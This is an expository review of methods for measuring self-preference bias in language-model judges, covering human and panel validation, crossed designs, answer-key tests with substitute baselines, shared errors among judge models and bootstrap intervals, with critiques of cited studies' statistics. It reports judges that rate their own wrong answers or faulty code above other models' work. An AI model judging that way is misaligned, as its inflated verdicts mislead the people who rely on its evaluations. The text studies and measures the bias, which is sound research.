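To test the panel, Chen and colleagues asked people to compare the answers that the tuned Llama 3.1 70B and 8B gave to 100 AlpacaEval instructions. People preferred the larger model's answer in 63% of cases, and the panel did in 66%. The two verdicts matched on 74 of the 100 items.

The win rates look close, but 26 disagreements leave a lot of room for chance. The standard error of the 3-point difference is

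√((0.26 − 0.03²)/100) = 5.1 points,

so the 95% interval runs from about −7 to 13. (If each of the 26 disagreements were a plain win for one model against a win for the other, the difference would have to be an even number. Some verdicts were probably ties, which would make the interval slightly narrower.)

On this evidence, the panel could overrate the stronger model by 13 points or underrate it by 7. An error of that size is too small to explain a score of 41.7, but it could easily produce or hide scores of 0.4 or 2.1. The results therefore don't show whether the study's larger judges slightly favour their own answers, treat both answers fairly or underrate their own. Sampling error in the main experiment adds uncertainty even if the panel is perfect. If a judge and the panel disagree on a quarter of 500 items, the interval around a small DBG score is about 4 points either way.

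None of this shows that the panel is wrong, since the human verdicts are also compatible with perfectly accurate win rates. An agreement of 74% doesn't disqualify the panel either, because it corresponds to a chance-corrected kappa of 0.43, close to the 0.48 between the two human annotators in *Who Judges Matters*. A win rate can be right even when many individual verdicts are wrong, if the errors cancel. Cancellation helps the harmful self-preference rate less, because that rate depends on identifying the particular pairs that the judge's answer should have lost.

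A larger gap in the validation is that both sets of answers came from Llama models, so they probably differed more in quality than in style. The main experiment also compares Llama with Qwen and Gemma, and a panel biased towards one family's style could misjudge those pairs but still pass this test.

### Crossed designs

In a crossed design, every judge assesses every model's answers. The results form a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each author, and a statistical model splits each cell into parts:

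score = overall average + judge's leniency + quality of the author's answers + extra for this judge and author.

In a table of scores by judge and author, self-preference is the extra score, beyond what quality explains, in the cells where judge and author are the same model. *Play Favorites* used human scores to measure quality, whereas here the measure is the other judges' shared verdict on each author's answers.

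*Who Judges Matters* applies the idea to model families. Judges from four families compared answers from all six pairings of those families, in both orders, on 194 prompts, which gave 9,312 verdicts. In a table with a row for each judge and a column for each family's answers, the obvious way to look for bias is to check along a row whether a judge prefers its own family's answers to other families'. The alternative is to check down a column whether a family's answers do better with their own family's judge than with the other three.

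| Family | Win rate with own family's judge | Average win rate with other judges | Column difference (points) | Row difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 | 5.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 | 16.0 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 | 5.7 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 | −0.4 |

The differences along the rows correlate at 0.95 with the families' overall strength, so Qwen, which wrote the best answers, appears highly biased, and Yi, which wrote the worst, appears fair. Down the columns, where the author stays the same, all four families benefit from their own judge, by 6.7 points on average (95% interval 5.3 to 8.4).

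The column difference slightly exaggerates each judge's favouritism, because the other judges favour their own families too. When the Qwen judge favours Qwen, it lowers the win rates of Llama, Gemma and Yi. If all four judges favour their own families equally, this effect accounts for a quarter of the difference. On average, judges gave their own family a win rate of 55.1% and each of the others 48.3%, which is consistent with this. Their favouritism is therefore about 5 points, measured from an even 50%.

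Unstable verdicts have the opposite effect. The judges reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the answers changed, and the study counts each reversal as a tie, which hides any preference on that pair. On the pairs with consistent verdicts, the difference was 21.1 points. This is not a corrected estimate, because some judges were much more consistent than others and contributed more of those pairs.

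### Three measures of one medical panel

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* used eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen, both to answer 620 questions that practising US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform and to judge the answers. For each question, every model received all eight answers without names and in random order, scored them from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them.

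The study reports three measures. Rank bias is how much closer to first a judge ranks its own answer than the other seven judges rank that same answer on average. Score bias is the same comparison using scores. The own-answer win rate is the share of rival answers that a judge ranks below its own.

| Judge | Rank bias (positions) | Score bias (points out of 5) | Own-answer win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
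| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The win rate does not control for quality. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above almost every rival, but the other judges usually put that answer at or near the top too. The score bias controls for quality but not for leniency. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges gave them, yet ranked them above 93.7% of their rivals. A judge that marks every answer down would produce this pattern even if it favoured itself.

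Ranks remove the effect of leniency, because every judge must assign each position once, but an answer already near the top can rise only a little. The published averages imply that the other judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers at about 2.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol's at about 4.7. Claude Opus 5's rank bias therefore could not exceed 1.0, and it reached 0.97, while GPT-5.6 Sol's could have reached 3.7. Because these limits differ, the order of the judges in the table is not a reliable ranking of how biased they are.

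The "other judges" also include a model from the same developer. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions closer to first than judges from other families did. According to the study, this result cannot separate family bias from self-preference, because the family average includes the model that wrote the answer. Combined with the main result, however, it can. Let *s* be the number of positions by which a model ranks its own answer above where the six judges from other families rank it, and let *f* be the same figure for the other model in its family. Then

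(*s* + *f*)/2 = 1.27 and *s* − *f*/7 = 1.22,

which gives about 1.4 positions for *s* and 1.2 for *f*. On average, a model's sibling favoured its answers almost as much as the model itself did. Most of the preference in this study therefore seems to belong to the family and not to the individual model.

Physicians have not finished their own blinded review of the answers. Until they do, GPT-5.6 Sol may be right about some of its answers and the rest of the panel wrong.

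### When adjustment makes the preference disappear

Chae and colleagues found no self-preference overall when judges did not know whose work they were scoring, but the result depends on how the researchers adjusted the data. Ten models each chose 20 items from a list of 200 one-sentence story elements, 30 times. All ten then scored each of the 300 selections three times on four 7-point scales. The analysis included a leniency term for each judge, a quality term for each author and one self-preference term shared by all the judges.

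With all ten judges, this term was 0.18 points (95% interval 0.13 to 0.23). The raw differences between the judges' scores for their own and others' selections also average 0.18. The adjustment could not have changed this average, because differences in quality cancel out when every author is also a judge.

The self-preference term fell to 0.003 (−0.05 to 0.06) only when Chae and colleagues excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had each used just two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on each scale. Excluding them was reasonable. The figures for the other eight judges imply that these two models' selections scored about a point lower than the rest. If a judge gives every selection 5.5, including its own weak ones, a statistical model with only a leniency term for each judge predicts about 4.5 for the weak selections and counts the extra point as self-preference.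 Giving each judge its own slope would avoid this error.

Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten judges and let self-preference differ between them. The average effect was not statistically significant on any scale, but individual effects varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.41 to 0.63 points depending on the scale. With that much variation, an average over ten judges is accurate only to within about 0.25 to 0.4 points. The study therefore gives no good evidence that judges generally favour themselves, and it does not settle whether particular judges favour or underrate themselves.

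Labels had a clearer effect in a second experiment, where judges scored selections marked as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model". Some of these labels were false. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on average, whether or not the judge had made the selection. In the medical study, naming the model behind each answer slightly reduced rank bias, by 0.09 positions. The two results need not conflict, since a model may not take the name of its own version to refer to itself.

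### Pairs that two models score as equal

Yang and colleagues avoid human labels by comparing only answers of apparently equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Both rated relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.25. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25.

Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equally rated ones, judging each pair in both orders. It won only if it picked its own answer both times. As a baseline, the same model judged pairs of equally rated answers by other models, with one answer in each pair chosen in advance as the target.

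LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs and the target in 43.4%, a bias of 31 points (95% interval 26 to 35). Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3% and the target in 42.2%, a bias of −23 points. Eight of the 20 models significantly favoured themselves and nine significantly underrated themselves, although seven of the 20 failed a separate test of recognising a clearly better answer.

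The baseline corrects for judges that change their verdict with the order of the answers, because such judges rarely pick any answer twice. It does not remove general preferences for a style or length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Each pair enters the baseline twice, with each answer as the target once, so the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that writes long answers and always prefers the longer one would pick its own answer in most pairs, but its baseline would be 50%, and the difference would count as self-preference.

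The pairs may not be equal in quality either. GPT-5's and Gemini's scores for the same answer differed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference that Yang and colleagues treat as negligible. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their groupings matched the automatic classification for 79.8% of pairs. That is respectable for deliberately difficult cases, but it doesn't show which answer was better in the remaining pairs. If a strong model's answers were usually better, its preference for them would be partly justified.

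### Tastes that models share

The main objection to all these methods is that outside models may share the judge's biases. Comparing the judge with a panel gives the judge's bias towards its own answers minus the panel's bias towards those same answers. Suppose a judge picks its own answers 10 points too often, and 6 of those points come from a bias towards long, neatly formatted text. If the panel has the same bias towards such text, the measured bias is only 4 points. If the panel instead favours the rival's answers, perhaps because its models are related to the rival, the measured bias will be too large.

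Adding more models to the panel helps less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The models tended to err on the same items, with an average correlation of 0.39 between their errors. The usual formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

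9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2.

The majority verdict of the nine-judge panel was right 72% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9% of cases. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to four to six independent ones.

More capable models may share even more errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found a correlation of 0.56 between the errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on a test of preferences between answers. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, but by the same formula the three were together equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

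Correlated errors can bias a study of favouritism if they favour particular authors. If a panel's mistakes help the judge's answers as often as they hurt them, its win rates are noisier but still correct on average. Two studies suggest that the mistakes do favour particular authors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overstate the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same provider, because a judge accepts a wrong answer if it would have given that answer itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared nine judges with 39 models and found that every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself. Leaving a judge's own model out of a ranking therefore does not make the ranking neutral.

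One response is to keep models from the judge's own family off the panel. The family preferences in *Who Judges Matters* and the medical study show that this is worth doing. Researchers sometimes overlook a relationship between models, though. Yang and colleagues say they excluded the families of their two scoring models, but they used Google's Gemini to score answers by Google's Gemma. If Gemini overrated those answers, the method would have paired them with answers that were actually better, and probably made Gemma look less biased than it is.

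Exclusion also does not remove any preferences that model families share. In Kohli's panel, the errors of models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than those of unrelated models, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's effective size from 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues likewise found that leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as Google's models did with one another.

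Mixing strong and weak models worked better. Adding five small open models to six leading ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. For a bias study, the greater variety may be worth a small loss of accuracy, but the weaker models' random errors could pull the panel's win rates towards 50%.

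The other reply is to check the panel against people or known answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends doing this separately for each combination of judge and author, since a panel can be accurate overall and still misjudge one model's answers. Hossain and colleagues propose using a small set of trusted examples to find mistakes that judges share. *Who Judges Matters* comes closest to such a check, because its human verdicts cover all six pairings of families. Chae and colleagues did not validate their scales against human ratings. Even a large human check will miss preferences that people and models share.

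## Checkable answers, and how a judge treats other models' mistakes

For some tasks, a program can check the answers. It can compare a mathematical result with the correct one, check which option a model chose in a multiple-choice question, or run code against tests. The quality reference then needs no annotators or panel of models, and it cannot have the judge's bias toward long or neatly formatted text. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over another model's correct one has made a mistake, but researchers disagree about how many of these mistakes are due to favouritism.

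### Eleven judges and their own wrong answers

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* had 11 judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families compare their own answers with those of seven other models, from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU (1,000 sampled multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first. To separate justified from harmful self-preference, the study looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

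When the strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer in such a pair, that answer was the correct one 97% of the time on MATH500 and 84% of the time on MMLU. For Llama 3.2 3B, the figures were 52% and 33%.

However, when Qwen2.5-72B's own answer was the wrong one, it picked that answer in 86% of cases on MATH500, 73.5% on MMLU and 63% on MBPP+. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.2 3B were 33%, 30% and 44%. The study concludes that stronger models make fewer mistakes but are worse at recognising their own.

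The 86% is a simple average of seven rates, one for each rival model. Five of them are 100%, and the other two are 53% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. Some of the 100% rates are based on very few problems. Against Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5-72B judged 98.8% of the pairs correctly, so its harmful rate of 100% is based on at most six of the 500 problems.

The smallest judges' harmful rates have a different problem. A judge that chooses by position should have a low harmful rate, because contradictory verdicts count as ties. Against GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-3B preferred its own answer on only 6 of the 500 mathematics problems, yet its published harmful rate is 36.3%. No fraction of six or fewer picks gives that percentage, so the study must have used different counting rules for the two figures. Qwen2.5-3B judged only about half of the pairs correctly on each benchmark, so its average harmful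 rates of 47% to 57.5% look like the result of guessing.

### Criteria that a program can check

An answer key can also test judges that assess one answer at a time. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They used 541 prompts from IFEval, with instructions such as "no commas", and 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, whose 5,685 tests each became a criterion. Twelve models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the answers and judged them.

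Pombal and colleagues measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They then divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its average rate for answers from models in other families. A judge that is equally lenient towards all models has a ratio of 1.

On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges had ratios significantly above 1. The ratio was 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5 (95% interval 17 to 25). These intervals are probably too narrow, because each problem has about 32 tests and the calculation treats them as independent. On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues count only two as statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio was 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.5).

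GPT-5 could have a ratio of 20 without passing most of its own faulty code. A judge has this ratio if it passes 20% of its own faulty code and 1% of other models', or 2% and 0.1%. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts, so its rate for other models was probably very low.

GPT-5 is also better at programming than most of the other models, so its failures tend to come from harder problems. To control for this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how accurately all twelve judges had assessed them, and recalculated the ratios within each group. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every group where it had failures to judge. GPT-oss-120B's ratio was 4.0 and 7.4 in the two easier groups, but fell to 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest, where the intervals include 1.

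This control is only partly convincing, because what is hard for the average judge may be easy for GPT-5. Within one group, GPT-5 might spot other models' errors on problems it can solve and miss its own errors on problems it can't. A closer comparison would use only tests that both GPT-5 and another model had failed, and check whether GPT-5 accepted its own code more often than the other model's.

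Other evidence on checkable instructions is weaker still. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction* (2026) found little or no effect, but its sample was too small to exclude effects below about 13 percentage points. When a model rejected a fix to its own answer that was known to be good, 97% of its stated reasons concerned supposed flaws rather than preference. These reasons are consistent with honest mistakes, although stated reasons are poor evidence of motive.

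### Replacing the judge's mistake with someone else's

Suppose a judge answers B to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer is C, and a rival model answers C. When the judge compares the two answers, it will probably repeat its mistake and choose B. It might be just as likely to choose B if another model had written that answer. In that case, its harmful rate on this question would be 100% even though it showed no favouritism.

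Roytburg and colleagues argue that much of the harmful self-preference in earlier studies is of this kind. A judge that failed a question may be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, whoever wrote them. Stronger judges may be especially prone to this, since the few questions they fail are likely to be ones that they answer wrongly with confidence or that are beyond their ability.

Their test starts with a question that the judge got wrong and a rival got right. The judge compares the two answers in both orders, and Roytburg and colleagues average the probabilities it gives to its own. They then replace the judge's answer with a wrong answer to the same question by a third model, keep the rival's answer, and run the comparison again. The result for each question is

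difference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the substitute's wrong answer).

If the judge is merely confused, the two probabilities should be about equal. If it favours itself, the first should be higher.

A paired t-test then divides the average difference by its standard error, to show whether it is larger than chance would readily produce.

For Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, the table gives an original rate of 54.1%, an adjusted rate of 20.0%, 20 items and a p-value of 0.00037. The judge gave substitutes' wrong answers an average probability of 54.1 − 20.0 = 34.1%, so the adjustment removes 34.1/54.1, or 63%, of the original rate. With 20 items, that p-value corresponds to a *t* of about 4.0, which implies a standard error of about 20.0/4.0 = 5 points. The 20-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but 20 items are too few to estimate its size precisely.

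The unadjusted rate of 54% is already far below the 86% in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparisons and averaged probabilities instead of counting choices. They also pooled the items, so rivals with one or two relevant problems no longer counted as much as GPT-4o.

### What remains after the comparison

Roytburg and colleagues applied the test to reruns of earlier experiments, with 37,448 pairs in all. The table shows some of the results. On AlpacaEval and the news summaries, which have no answer key, a "losing" answer is one that the quality reference ranked below the rival's.

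| Judge and task | Probability for own losing answer | Probability for substitute | Difference (points) | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, MMLU | 67.6% | 50.5% | 17.1 | 66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1% | 32.3% | 6.8 | 2,038 |
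| Qwen2.5 0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSUM | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Qwen2.5 0.5B is the clearest case of confusion. Its DBG score of 41.7 points in *Beyond the Surface* could also have come from a judge that flipped a coin. Here the model gave almost exactly 50% to losing answers, whether it had written them or not.

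By contrast, the larger Qwen models had differences of 10 (7B), 13 (14B), 17 (32B) and 19 (72B) points on MMLU, all statistically significant. A 10-point difference also remained for Qwen2.5-72B on MBPP+. A judge's general inability to recognise wrong answers does not explain these differences.

The average fall was 68% on questions about truthfulness, 99% on MATH500 and more than 140% on each collection of news summaries. Each figure is the average of the judges' percentage falls, and a judge's fall is more than 100% if its difference is negative. The averages therefore mix judges with no apparent bias, judges that seem to underrate themselves and judges that keep a third or more of the original rate.

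The paper concludes that only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the baseline set by the substitutes. This figure, which is easy to misread, is a share of the total probability that judges gave to their own losing answers. The other 89.6% was no more than they gave to the substitutes' losing answers. Pooling the published results for MATH500, MMLU, MBPP+, AlpacaEval, translation, truthfulness and the two news collections, weighted by the number of items, leaves a similar excess of 9.6%, which supports this reading.

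The abstract also says that 51% of "examples" remain statistically significant. A single example cannot be statistically significant, so the 51% must refer to combinations of a judge and a task. On the same eight datasets, 27 of 51 combinations (53%) have a p-value below 0.05. The abstract says these cover 89.6% of the total probability, which implies that most of the self-preference remained after the test. The conclusion says the opposite. The summary for general readers says that true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported "instances", but the 89.6% is not a count of instances. The two findings are compatible, because about half of the judge-and-task combinations show some excess, but the excess is usually small compared with the original rate.

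The p-values come from a one-sided test, which detects only judges that favour themselves. Llama 3.2 3B's −12.6 points on MMLU has a p-value of 1.000, which is no evidence of favouritism. A two-sided test would probably have shown that this judge gave its own wrong answers significantly less credit than other models' wrong answers.

Reasoning before the verdict, a proposed remedy for favouritism, can make a judge more accurate without making it more even-handed. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that it cut Qwen2.5-7B's harmful rate on MATH500 from 57% to 19%, and Qwen2.5-32B's from 71% to 56%. Roytburg and colleagues compared how reasoning judges treated their own and substitutes' answers, and found mixed results. Qwen2.5-7B's difference between the two rose from 9 points without reasoning to 19 with it on MATH500, but fell from 10 to −5 on MMLU. These comparisons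 are rough because the runs with reasoning covered many more items.

### Whether the substitutes are a fair match

Two answers can both lose to the same rival and still differ in quality. One wrong solution may contain a single slip in the last line, while another makes no sense from the start. The test measures

difference = favouritism − extra appeal of the substitute,

where the second term is how much more convincing the judge finds the substitute for reasons unrelated to authorship. If a judge adds 10 points to its own answers, but the substitutes are 15 points more convincing, the difference is −5 and real favouritism disappears from view. If the substitutes are less convincing, a fair judge appears biased.

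This may be what happened with GPT-4's summaries. The substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, which are newer than GPT-4 and may well write better summaries. GPT-4 gave them 67% and 70% against opponents that had supposedly beaten them. The negative differences are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 underrates itself. They also do not rule out the excess that the human votes in Panickssery and colleagues' study suggested.

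Wrong answers can also differ in a way that makes a fair judge look biased. In the multiple-choice example, the judge's own wrong answer is B, but a substitute's may be D. The judge can reject D simply because it disagrees, while it usually agrees with its own wrong answer. The difference then comes from which answer the judge considers correct, and would appear even if the judge had no preference for its own writing.

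Roytburg and colleagues checked for both problems. First, they kept only substitutes with the same wrong final answer as the judge. Second, they kept only the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's. The table shows the average differences across MATH500, MMLU and MBPP+ for four of the eleven judges, with standard errors in brackets.

| Judge | All substitutes | Same wrong answer | Two closest in accuracy |
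|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 (1.7) | 7.9 (2.5) | 7.9 (3.8) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 11.6 (1.7) | 11.8 (2.4) | 3.9 (3.9) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4 (1.8) | 13.5 (2.3) | 2.1 (3.2) |
| Gemma 2 27B | −6.8 (1.8) | −4.1 (2.7) | 3.2 (3.8) |

Qwen2.5-72B passes both checks, though with a smaller difference. Qwen2.5-32B and Llama 3.3 70B still favour themselves when the substitute gives the same wrong answer, so disagreement about the answer cannot fully explain their preference. But their differences are no longer distinguishable from zero when the substitutes have similar ability. The paper describes the checks as consistent with the main results and says that only two judges changed sign, but four of the eleven did across the three columns, though all four had differences within 7 points of zero. The averages also don't quite match the main results, where Qwen2.5-72B's three differences average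 16.5 points, so the direction is more informative than the exact size.

Judges' win rates correlated at 0.85 with the average win rates of their substitutes, so strong judges usually had strong substitutes, but this does not show that the two answers to a particular question were equally convincing. If a judge favoured its own model family, it would also favour substitutes from that family, which would make its bias towards itself look smaller. Excluding those substitutes made little difference.

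Roytburg and colleagues also found that, on questions a judge had failed, its uncertainty when assessing its own answer correlated at 0.85 with its uncertainty when assessing a substitute. This fits their view that hard questions make judges unreliable whoever wrote the answer. But a judge could be uncertain in both cases and still lean slightly towards its own answer.

The labels are another weakness on tasks without an answer key. For AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness, the test took its labels from the three-model panel in *Beyond the Surface*. The panel members agreed fairly well (kappas of 0.60 to 0.68), but they may share mistakes. If the panel wrongly marks some of a judge's answers as losing, the judge is right to choose them. If the judge is also stronger than its substitutes, this will happen to its own answers more often than to theirs, and even a fair judge will show a positive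 difference. Gemma 2 9B's 23 points on AlpacaEval are therefore weaker evidence of favouritism than a similar difference on MMLU would be.

### Correctness and open-ended writing

With an answer key, all correct answers count as equally good and all wrong ones as equally bad. Studies that keep only pairs with exactly one correct answer discard pairs of correct answers that differ in clarity, length or tone. A judge that always chose the correct answer in the remaining pairs would have a harmful rate of zero, even if it always preferred its own prose when both answers were correct.

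Most open-ended writing is like this. There is no single correct condolence letter or travel blog post, but the judge's taste can have the same effect as its mistaken belief in the multiple-choice example, shaping both its own answer and its verdict. To find out whether the judge favours itself or just that style, a researcher would need a substitute answer of the same style and quality, and only people or other models can confirm that the quality matches.

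Pombal and colleagues give some idea of how results can change between the two kinds of task. They repeated their study on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with 48,562 criteria, many of them subjective. GPT-5's ratio fell from 20 on code to 1.5 on HealthBench. Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 1.7 to 0.9 and Llama 4 Scout's from 1.2 to 0.8, so both went from favouring themselves to disfavouring themselves. Gemma 3 12B's rose from 0.97 to 1.03.

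Part of this change may come from the quality reference, which on HealthBench was a majority vote of five models from the same families as the judges. Pombal and colleagues note that such a panel makes self-preference look smaller than it is. Even so, after allowing for its general leniency, GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points higher than the panel did on a 100-point scale, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself 10.9 points higher. Judges were more likely to overrate themselves on communication and emergency referrals than on accuracy. They showed comparatively little self-preference on criteria about following instructions, which are the easiest to check.

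## Bootstrap confidence intervals: what to resample and how

A simple formula gives the standard error of a percentage, but no such formula exists for some bias estimates that involve several steps, such as a majority vote, a regression and a correction for noise. The bootstrap can give confidence intervals for both.

Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, explains that a researcher would ideally repeat the study many times with new questions to see how much the result changed. Because that is too expensive, the researcher treats the existing sample as a stand-in for all possible questions and draws new samples from it.

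### The procedure

Suppose a study has *n* items, each consisting of a question, the judge's own answer and a rival's answer. The judge has compared the two answers in both orders, and three people have each picked the better one. The bootstrap then has five steps:

1. Draw *n* items at random with replacement, so that some items appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Copy all the data for each drawn item: the judge's verdicts in both orders and every person's verdict. An item drawn twice counts twice.
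3. Recompute the whole bias estimate from this resample, including the adjustment for quality.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 10,000 times and keep every estimate.
5. Sort the estimates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

Step 3 should re-estimate the quality adjustment in every resample, because the adjustment is itself an estimate. If a researcher fits a regression once and reuses its slope throughout, the interval leaves out the uncertainty in the slope. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), which compares generative models with human raters, avoids this problem. In each of its 10,000 resamples, it recomputes both the averages and the standard deviation it divides them by.

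### Ten items by hand

The table shows an invented study with ten items. For each item, the judge gets 1 if it picked its own answer in both orders, 0.5 if in only one and 0 if in neither.

| Item | Judge's score for its own answer | People preferring the judge's answer (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
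| 9 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The judge picked its own answer 70% of the time, and people preferred that answer in 15 of 30 votes, or 50%. The win-rate surplus is therefore 20 percentage points. Most people preferred the other answer on items 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The judge's scores on those five items add up to 2.5, so the harmful self-preference rate is 2.5/5, or 50%.

Three resamples might look like this:

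| Items drawn | Judge's rate | Human rate | Surplus (points) | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 75% | 36.7% | 38.3 | 4.5/7 = 64% |
| 1, 2, 4, 4, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 10 | 55% | 60.0% | −5.0 | 0.5/4 = 13% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 9, 10 | 80% | 53.3% | 26.7 | 2.5/4 = 63% |

The first resample includes item 5 twice. On that item the judge picked its own answer both times and nobody agreed, so the surplus nearly doubles. The second resample leaves item 5 out, and the surplus becomes negative. The harmful rate varies even more because the number of items the judge's answer lost also changes. It is seven in the first resample and four in the others.

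Ten items have only 92,378 different resamples, ignoring order. Weighting each by its probability puts the 2.5th percentile of the surplus at −1.7 points and the 97.5th at 45.0. Drawing 10,000 resamples at random gives nearly this interval, and drawing ten million gives it almost exactly, but the extra draws don't make it narrower.

Drawing more resamples reduces the random error from resampling but adds no information beyond the original items. Hesterberg recommends 10,000 for routine use, so that two people analysing the same data get nearly the same interval. With about 15,000, there is a 95% chance that the share of the bootstrap distribution beyond an endpoint is between 2.25% and 2.75%, close to the intended 2.5%. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) used 5,000 resamples to compare agreement among AI judges with agreement among human examiners.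 Krippendorff's alpha was 0.39 higher for the AI judges, but the interval ran from 0.03 to 0.76 because there were only 15 graded items.

### Items, verdicts and pairs

Hesterberg's general rule is to resample data the way they were originally generated. In most bias studies, the researcher sampled questions and then collected several verdicts on each, so the bootstrap should resample questions and keep each question's verdicts together. Resampling verdicts individually would treat three verdicts on one pair of answers as if they concerned three different pairs.

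Sometimes the right unit to resample is larger than a question. *EgoIntent* (2026) tested people and models on 320 short steps taken from 32 videos. Steps from the same video resemble one another, so the paper's bootstrap draws 32 videos, keeps every human response and model prediction for each, and recomputes the gap between people and models. Similarly, if a judge compares its summary of one article with summaries by several rivals, all the comparisons for that article should be resampled together.

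If the researcher fixed the number of items of each kind, the bootstrap should keep those numbers. Panickssery and colleagues took 50 articles from each of two news collections for their human evaluation, so a resample should contain 50 from each.

Resampling the judge's and people's verdicts on each item together also makes the estimate more precise. In the ten-item example, the bootstrap standard error of the surplus is 12.0 points, but it would be 16.6 if the researcher drew one set of items for the judge's rate and another for the human rate.

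### Whether to resample the raters

If the same three annotators rated every item, a bootstrap that redraws only items shows how the result might change with different items but not with different annotators. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people evaluate long summaries, keeps the summaries fixed and redraws the annotators of each one, so its intervals reflect differences between annotators but not the choice of summaries.

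A researcher who wants the result to hold for both new items and new raters has to resample both. When every rater has rated every item, the data form a grid, and the bootstrap draws rows and columns separately. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains how to count the copies: if a resample includes one rater twice and one item three times, that rater's rating of that item appears six times.

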